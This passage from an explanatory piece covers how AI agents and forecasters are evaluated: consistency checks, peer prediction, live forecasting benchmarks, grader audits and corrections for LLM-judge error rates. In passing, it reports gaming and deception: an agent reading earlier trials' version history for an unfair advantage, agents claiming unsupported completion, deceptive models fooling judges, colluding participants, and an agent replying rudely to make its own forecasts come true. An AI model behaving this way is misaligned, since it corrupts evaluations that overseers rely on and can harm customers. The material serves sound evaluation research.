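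Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the key on 60% of the pairs. The others scored from about 41% upwards, and none could be distinguished from guessing. Each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. One such score among 19 models could be luck. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. This makes luck a less convincing explanation, although both tests used the same pairs.

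Much of the difficulty came from a small group of pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different questions, so its total of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, the models tended to prefer the more direct answer, although the rubric told them not to focus on directness. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and researchers therefore reflects how the models read their instructions rather than how well they judge research.

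The comparison with people is also uneven because the researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. The 77% therefore reflects researchers' judgement after talking to a colleague. All ten researchers came from two organisations, and other safety researchers might have different preferences.

General ability predicted these scores poorly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the best models on general agent tests at the time. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, and point to Fable 5's better score on pairs from different questions.

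A low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model judges research badly, because the answer key records only what researchers preferred. A model that correctly predicted that a popular technique would fail would lose points for every proposal it rejected for that reason. When the research can be carried out, its results can serve as the reference instead, and Baig and colleagues cite earlier studies that measure research taste this way.

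## Scoring answers when no reference exists

Research results can take years to arrive, and expert panels are expensive and their members may disagree. Without either, an evaluator can check whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other, compare them with other respondents' answers, or record them and score them once the outcome is known. For example, nobody knows yet whether the customer with the broken kettle will order from the shop again within a year, but an evaluator can test the agent's forecast in all three ways.

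### Consistency checks

A consistency check asks related questions in separate sessions and tests whether the answers could all be right together. Suppose the agent gives a 0.7 probability that the customer will order again and, in another session, a 0.5 probability that the customer won't. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If the agent had to trade at its own probabilities, a bettor could sell it a $0.70 ticket that pays $1 if the customer orders again and a $0.50 ticket that pays $1 if not. The bettor would collect $1.20, pay out $1 and keep $0.20 whether or not the customer orders again.

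The check proves that the two forecasts are off by at least 0.2 in total, whatever the true probability is, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. It also can't confirm that a forecast is right. An agent that answered 0.9 and 0.1 would pass even if only 30% of such customers came back.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such checks, including these four:

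| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | The customer orders again, or doesn't |
| Paraphrase | Equal probabilities for the same event | "Orders again" and "makes another purchase" |
| Consequence | $P(A)\leq P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | An order within a month is no likelier than one within a year |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | The customer orders again, and the order includes a kettle |

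To put all the checks on one scale, they calculate the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker that uses the forecasts as prices and a logarithmic scoring rule. For forecasts $a$ for an event and $b$ for its negation, the profit is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The kettle forecasts give 0.043, which is above the 0.01 at which a check counts as failed. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, even though their total is also 0.1 away from 1, because the logarithm penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

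Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
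|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. These results come from few forecasters and may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

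Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy on real outcomes. Training for accuracy can work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of the events it forecast also made it more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. A developer who rewards consistency alone could end up with a model that answers 50% to everything, because that passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

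Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, most of them newer, with a measure that covers every logical relation in a set of events. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's next daily return, such as whether it would fall in a given range, or in either of two ranges. Their measure is the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar of total stake, from betting at the model's probabilities. It equals the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that changing each probability by at most $\varepsilon$ can make them all consistent. For the kettle forecasts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, because changing them by at most 0.1 can give 0.6 and 0.4, which are consistent.

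The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some of this agreement may come from memorization, since several models had training data from after the test dates, and a model that has memorized an outcome will be accurate and consistent. The experiment also covered only stock returns.

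In further tests with GPT-OSS-120B, the consistency of the forecasts depended on how the evaluator asked. Mentioning that the requester's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts less consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency. An evaluator should ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can make its forecasts agree without knowing any more about the stock.

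### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a respondent by comparing its answers with those of another respondent. As with Cohen's κ, the score has to allow for agreement by chance. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse a method by Dasgupta and Ghosh that subtracts the agreement to be expected on unrelated items:

$$\text{score}=\Pr(\text{same answer on the same item})-\Pr(\text{same answer on different items})$$

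Suppose two LLM judges grade 100 recommendations about late returns. One passes 80, the other passes 70, and they agree on 80. If a program instead pairs one judge's verdict on a recommendation with the other's verdict on an unrelated one, both are passes with probability $0.8\times0.7=0.56$ and both are fails with probability $0.2\times0.3=0.06$. The judges then agree 62% of the time, so their score is $0.80-0.62=0.18$. If both always answered "pass", they would agree 100% of the time on the same items and on different ones, and would score 0. One judge that always answers "pass" is enough to bring the expected score down to 0. (The score is the numerator of Cohen's κ, which here would be $0.18/0.38=0.47$.)

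Shnayder and colleagues prove that no other strategy gives a higher expected score than honest reporting, under these assumptions:

- The items are alike in advance, and respondents don't know which ones the program will use to reward agreement and which to subtract it.
- When one respondent's honest view is "pass", "pass" becomes more likely from the other, and every other answer becomes less likely.
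- Respondents care only about their score and have no other information on which to coordinate.

The condition about likely answers often fails for graded scales. If one grader gives an essay 4 out of 5, a 5 from the other grader may also become more likely, and both can then gain by reporting 4 and 5 as the same grade. In data from online courses, the condition held for about a third of the three-level scales and none of the longer ones. Shnayder and colleagues propose a variant that also rewards pairs of different answers that tend to occur together.

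Coordination on the wrong feature is a more serious problem for LLM judges. Suppose half of the recommendations are long, and both judges pass exactly those. Their verdicts match 100% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so they score 0.50, well above the 0.18 from honest judging. The same can happen if the items are of several recognisable kinds. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) reports that earlier methods of this type didn't cover that case. Two judges that both swap "pass" and "fail" would also keep their score. A score near zero is evidence that the two judges share no information about the items, though the fault could lie with either judge. A high score can't confirm that they measure quality, so an evaluator should also check a random sample of items against the truth where possible.

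Real agents can share blind spots without intending to coordinate. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding and Guo (2026) had four agents forecast all 104 matches. The agents made the same top pick in 92% of matches, but none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

### Can weaker models score stronger ones?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free-text answers. A small language model, the predictor, estimates how likely another participant's answer $A_t$ is, with and without seeing the answer $A_s$ under evaluation:

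$$\text{score}=\ln\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln\Pr(A_t)$$

If seeing $A_s$ raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The idea is that a participant who understands a problem can help the predictor anticipate both correct answers and typical mistakes.

With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the method tended to score the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 above the 70-billion version, and the 70-billion version above the 8-billion one. Small predictors could also detect deception when the participants were over 100 times their size, while ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues think that a weak predictor has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

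The scores were much less useful for deciding whether a particular answer was correct. The table gives their correlation with correctness for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with tiny models, but a 7-billion-parameter model worked better as an ordinary judge. Even a good method would have a correlation below 1 here, because a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. Averaged by domain, the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

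The method also depends on the other participants. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The mathematical guarantees don't cover participants who collude, and the participants all came from model families that are well behind current ones. Weaker models can help rank stronger ones and detect some deception, but there is little evidence that they can certify a stronger model's answer.

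### Live forecasting benchmarks

The most direct way to test a forecast is to wait for the outcome. Before the event, the evaluator records the forecast and the rule for deciding the outcome, then afterward applies a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. In a live benchmark, the agent answers only questions that are still open. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, but many together can show that a forecaster is overconfident.

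ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. It adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale where, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

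The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

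A Metaculus contest in which people and programs forecast during the same season had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the result applies to the best systems, not to AI forecasters in general.

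These results don't show how well the same systems would do on other kinds of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers this the main open issue now that AI forecasters match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Outcomes also can't settle questions of value, such as whether the hospital stay deserved an exception.

### Delay and leaked answers

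A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. A preliminary leaderboard ranks it after about ten days, using only dataset questions, but early rankings can change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March, and three had fallen below it by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

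When a question is about the distant future, the developer may have replaced the model long before anyone knows the answer. Consistency checks can help score its forecasts in the meantime. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks for questions that resolve by 2028.

Many evaluators avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means asking about past events as if they had not happened yet. The answer can leak in several ways. For example, the model may have read it in training if the event happened before its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how leakage makes the measured error smaller than the error the model would make without it.

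Date-restricted searches can still leak answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked 393 past questions with Google's date filter and found a page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of them, often because somebody had updated an old page. A model given leak-free documents had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its score was 0.10 when the documents stated the answer or strongly hinted at it.

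The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. News articles from the following year will hardly mention it, so a program that writes questions from those articles will rarely ask about it, although a forecaster working before the shutdown would have faced questions about it. Using copies of web pages saved before the event prevents leaks through search, but only live questions avoid all three problems.

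### When a decision changes the outcome

Suppose the agent forecasts an 80% chance that the kettle customer will leave if the shop refuses the return. The manager reads the forecast and approves the return, so nobody will find out whether the customer would have left after a refusal.

The shop could score only the forecasts for customers it refused, but those customers may be unusual. Suppose half of the customers with late requests are regulars, of whom 20% would leave after a refusal, and half are new, of whom 60% would leave. An agent that can't tell them apart would be right to forecast 40% for everyone. If managers refuse only regulars, 20% of the refused customers leave, and the agent's forecast looks twice as high as it should be. Deciding some borderline requests at random would fix this, because the refused customers would then resemble the rest. The shop would lose some customers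 this way, so it makes most sense when managers are nearly evenly split on a request.

Scoring decisions by their results also requires many cases. In Ding and Guo's World Cup test, the four agents' betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%, even though they nearly always picked the same result. Chance could explain much of that range. If a bettor with no skill placed equal bets at even odds on 104 matches, the standard error of their return would be about 10 percentage points.

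An agent that acts on its own forecasts can also improve its record by making them come true. If it has forecast a 90% chance that a customer will complain, it can make a complaint more likely by replying rudely. The shop should therefore score the agent's forecasts separately from the results of its actions, and preferably have another system make the forecasts.

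## Measuring and correcting the errors of graders

A grader that fails good runs lowers an agent's score just as the agent's own mistakes would, and nobody can tell from the score alone which caused the drop. To measure a grader's errors, people have to judge the same runs and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

### An audit of four benchmarks

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, July 2026) had three experts check the benchmark's verdicts on 496 tasks. The experts read the complete trajectories, including tool results and state changes, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

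| Benchmark | Grader | Agent's model | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database state and required statements | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Call matching and simulator state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Neither programs nor LLM judges were clearly more reliable. The samples are small, with 95% intervals of about 6% to 17% for τ²-bench and 8% to 22% for MCP-Atlas, so the difference between the two benchmarks could be due to chance.

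A grader's disagreement rate can be higher than the error in the score, because false fails and false passes cancel out in the total. The 11 disagreements on τ²-bench were 8 false fails and 3 false passes, so the score was only 5 tasks (4.5 points) too low. Each wrong verdict still misleads a developer who uses the individual verdicts to debug or train an agent.

In one of the false fails, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. It failed because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. (The paper files this case under retail, although it is plainly an airline task.)

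In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the reference state was the same as the starting state and no other check required a return. The paper doesn't explain why the reference state included no return. If the shop's policy ruled out a return, the handover may have been reasonable and the experts' verdict would be open to dispute.

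BFCL's errors came largely from comparing states too strictly. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, its grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state differed from the reference. In some of these the agent had left out a required action, but in others the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request.

The audit tested only one model per benchmark, and the rates may differ for other agents. An agent that fails more often gives a grader fewer chances for false fails and more for false passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have a rival benchmark to promote, Tool-Veritas, which checks the state with a program and uses an LLM judge only for things like the quality of the agent's messages. They report that it agreed with experts on 95.5% of 420 runs and produced no false passes. But those runs come from their own tasks, so the result doesn't show that their method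 would have graded the audited tasks any better.

### What the two LLM judges see

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks that agents carry out with real online services. Each task comes with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. A judge scores the agent's final answer against one fact at a time, giving 1 point if the answer covers the fact, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 otherwise. The agent passes a task if its average score is at least 0.75.

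This judge is not given the tool calls, so it gives full credit to any valid path, but also to a lucky guess. An answer that omits one fact passes if the list has four facts (0.75) and fails if it has three (0.67). False statements about anything not on the list do not lower the score.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising the news. A model acting as judge receives the task, a list of key points that a successful run must cover, the whole trajectory and the descriptions of the tools, then labels the run "success" or "failure". With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, these labels matched people's verdicts on about 80% of the runs by Claude models.

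The audit found only 69% agreement. The auditors ran the benchmark with software that differs from Mo and colleagues' description, which may explain part of the gap. The software uses a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as its default judge and writes new key points for every evaluation instead of using the ones that people had checked.

### One agent, 23 scores

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times without changing anything. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which tends to grow with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of this size, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than 15 points about one time in twenty.

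Much of this variation is the noise expected from a small test. If an agent had a 69.4% chance of passing each of 95 tasks, independently, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The figure would be lower if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed others. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is slightly higher than 4.7, but 23 runs are too few to be sure that the difference is real.

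The agent acts differently in each run, and the judge can also give different verdicts on the same run. The two sources add up as variances:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

An evaluator can separate them by saving the trajectories from one run and having the judge grade them many times. If those scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, the agent would account for $\sqrt{5.4^2-3^2}\approx4.5$ points. Grading once with fixed key points and once with new ones would also show how much the changing key points contribute. The auditors didn't do this, so nobody knows how the 5.4 points divide. The split affects how best to reduce the noise, because repeated grading doesn't require running the agent again but reduces only the judge's share, while repeated trials reduce both.

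Replacing the judge can also shift scores in one direction. Mo and colleagues regraded all their saved trajectories with a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1's score fell from 39% to 27%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 79% to 78%. The ranking of the 12 models hardly changed, but the gap between these two grew from 40 to 51 points.

### Repairs that changed the scores

Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% because of less restrictive agent software and repairs to the grading. Princeton HAL, which runs the leaderboard, lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with the less restrictive software, before anyone corrected the grading by hand (*Claude Code*). The software therefore accounts for about 36 of the 53 points, and the corrected grading for about 17. HAL now declares the benchmark solved on its leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

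The older model Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 42% on that page, using the freer software. A score of 42% could therefore come from a weaker model in good conditions or from a much stronger one whose software and grader lowered its score.

METR found a different fault in the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. According to Anthropic, several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models such as Claude, which followed the instruction, therefore did worse than models that ignored the target. Adding more tasks of this kind wouldn't have averaged out the error, because it always favoured the same models.

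### Correcting a score for known error rates

If an evaluator can't repair a grader but knows how often it errs, a formula can correct the total. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good runs that the grader passes. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad runs that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true success rate, the grader's pass rate $p$ consists of good runs that it passes and bad runs that it passes by mistake:

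$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of one agent's runs and 69% of another's. The corrected rates are $(0.62+0.8-1)/0.7=60\%$ and $(0.69+0.8-1)/0.7=70\%$. The judge's pass rate was 2 points too high for the first agent and 1 point too low for the second, so a 10-point gap looked like 7.

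The denominator, here 0.7, is called Youden's $J$. It is the fraction of a real difference that shows up in the judge's scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can be right most of the time and still have a low $J$. Like κ, $J$ is 0 for a judge that passes everything, and no formula can then recover the true rate from its verdicts.

### How many runs people have to label

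The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample of human-labelled runs. Suppose people label 200 random runs and find 120 good and 80 bad. The judge passes 108 of the good runs and fails 64 of the bad ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and its estimated specificity is 0.8. If the judge then passes 620 of 1,000 further runs, the corrected rate is again 60%.

The uncertainty of that figure comes from three sources. With $n$ further runs, $m_1$ labelled good runs and $m_0$ labelled bad runs,

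$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

The 95% margin is 8 points either way, compared with 3 points for the uncorrected 62%. The 3-point margin is misleading because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. Having the judge grade more runs shrinks only the first term, so the margin would still be 6.8 points even with an unlimited number of runs.

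The 200 human labels would also have given a margin of 6.8 points without any judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both, even in the most favourable case, where half of the runs are good. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

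(Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example the corrected rate is 0%, so the lower half of the interval falls below zero and drops out. Most evaluators will need more labels for that precision.)

Comparing two conditions takes even more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled responses per condition, and its corrected difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

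### What prediction-powered inference adds

The correction above uses the labelled runs only to learn the judge's error rates. It ignores another useful fact, which is that people passed 60% of them. Prediction-powered inference starts from that human result. It then adjusts the result if the judge's verdicts suggest that the labelled runs were easier or harder than the rest:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\hat p_{\text{rest}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

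$\bar y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of labelled runs that human graders passed, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the remaining runs and on the labelled ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. In the example, the judge passed 62% of both groups, so the estimate stays at 60%. If it had passed 65% of the remaining runs, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 would raise the estimate to 61.8%.

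As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased. These are the 95% margins in the example, in points:

| Method | 1,000 further judged runs | Unlimited judged runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Correction by error rates | ±8.0 | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | ±5.2 | ±4.8 |

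Without the judge, people would have to label about 400 runs to reach a margin of 4.8 points, so the judge halves the labelling here. When the judge is poor, the best $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

The method needs labels from a random sample of the runs that the evaluator wants to score. Labels from an older, weaker agent would bias the result. Lee and colleagues show that the correction by error rates still works with such labels, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both agents.

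### When the errors differ between agents

That condition can easily fail. Suppose two shop agents both succeed in 60% of their runs. The judge has its usual error rates for agent A, but agent B describes its failures more persuasively, so the judge's specificity for B is only 0.6. The judge then passes 62% of A's runs and 70% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60% and 71%, which widens the false gap between the agents from 8 to 11 points.

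Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The small model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of the difference:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
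| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong result worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. Only prediction-powered inference put the better model clearly ahead, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value.

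Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models. These checks can expose a bad comparison, but a comparison can pass them and still be wrong. On the mathematics questions, the judge's $J$ values for the two models were close enough that chance could explain the difference, but applying the same error rates to both models gave an estimated difference of −8.9 points when the true difference was +0.3.

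### Biases of LLM judges

Judges' error rates differ between agents partly because judges respond to things other than the quality of the work. In the experiments described earlier, judges rewarded a confident tone, were swayed by the order of two answers and followed a wrong reference. An evaluator can reduce the effect of tone by having the judge grade the agent's actions without its closing message, and people can check the references for errors.

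Judges also tend to believe the agent's own account of its work. This explained 45% of the disagreements between people and the judge that Mo and colleagues used. The judge could read the whole trajectory but still accepted claims of completion that the trajectory didn't support, so a program should check the end state where possible. Another 30% of the disagreements were about whether a partial solution was good enough, and 17.5% were about how much detail to demand.

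Some judges are stricter than others. Bandi and colleagues had three judges grade all 20 models on MCP-Atlas, and each model's scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the highest average pass rate, 65.4%, and GPT-5.4 the lowest, 62.3%. Such differences can matter when comparing the top three models, which are within 4 points of each other. An evaluator should therefore use the same version of one judge for every agent.

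A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Bandi and colleagues saw no sign of this. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second when Gemini was the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. But one model's rank is a weak test, and it would be better to compare each judge's scores for its own developer's models with other judges' scores for the same models, after adjusting for how strict each judge is overall.

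A panel of judges helps less than one might expect. When Mo and colleagues had ten models vote on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, the vote agreed with people on 77.9% of the runs. The best single judge agreed with people on 81.1% and the worst on 58.9%. If ten judges each agreed with people 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would agree about 90% of the time, so the real judges must share many of their mistakes. A vote is still a reasonable precaution for an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best.

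Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. The evaluator should then pass those cases to a person, because dropping them would limit the score to the runs that are easy to judge.

### Routine tests of the harness

Some grading errors are cheap to find before any real agent takes the test. The evaluator runs a few cases whose correct verdicts are known and looks for surprises:

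- **A reference solution must pass every grader.** In the shop, this is run A. A solution that exactly met the target in METR's faulty tasks would have failed and exposed the problem. Someone other than the task's writer should produce the solution, since a writer who believes that the flights cost $1,628 would put that figure in both the solution and the grader.
- **A valid alternative must pass too.** Run B, which reads the policy first, would expose a grader that insists on one order of calls.
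- **An idle agent must fail.** Zhu and colleagues' dummy agent, which passed so many of τ-bench's airline tasks, also passed 6% of the retail ones. If the right outcome is a refusal, the grader needs another sign of work, such as a lookup of the ticket or a correct explanation.
- **An agent that says everything must fail.** Zhu and colleagues note that some τ-bench tasks require only a trivial text such as "4". An agent can pass these by printing all the data it can find.
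- **Known bad runs must fail.** Runs C and D test whether the graders notice a missing identity check and a missing return.

The evaluator should also confirm that trials leave nothing behind for later ones. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

These tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to look for, so people also need to read a random sample of real trajectories. They should judge each run before seeing the grader's verdict, and read passes as well as fails. A team that rereads only the failed runs will find only false fails, so every correction will raise the score.

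The same reading can also correct the score. Suppose the grader passed 62% of the shop agent's runs. People read 40 of the passed runs and find 35 good, then read 20 of the failed runs and find 3 good. The estimated success rate is

$$0.62\times\frac{35}{40}+0.38\times\frac{3}{20}\approx0.60$$

with a margin of about 9 points either way, compared with 12 points for 60 human labels alone. At the auditors' pace of 11 minutes per task, reading the 60 runs would take about 11 hours.
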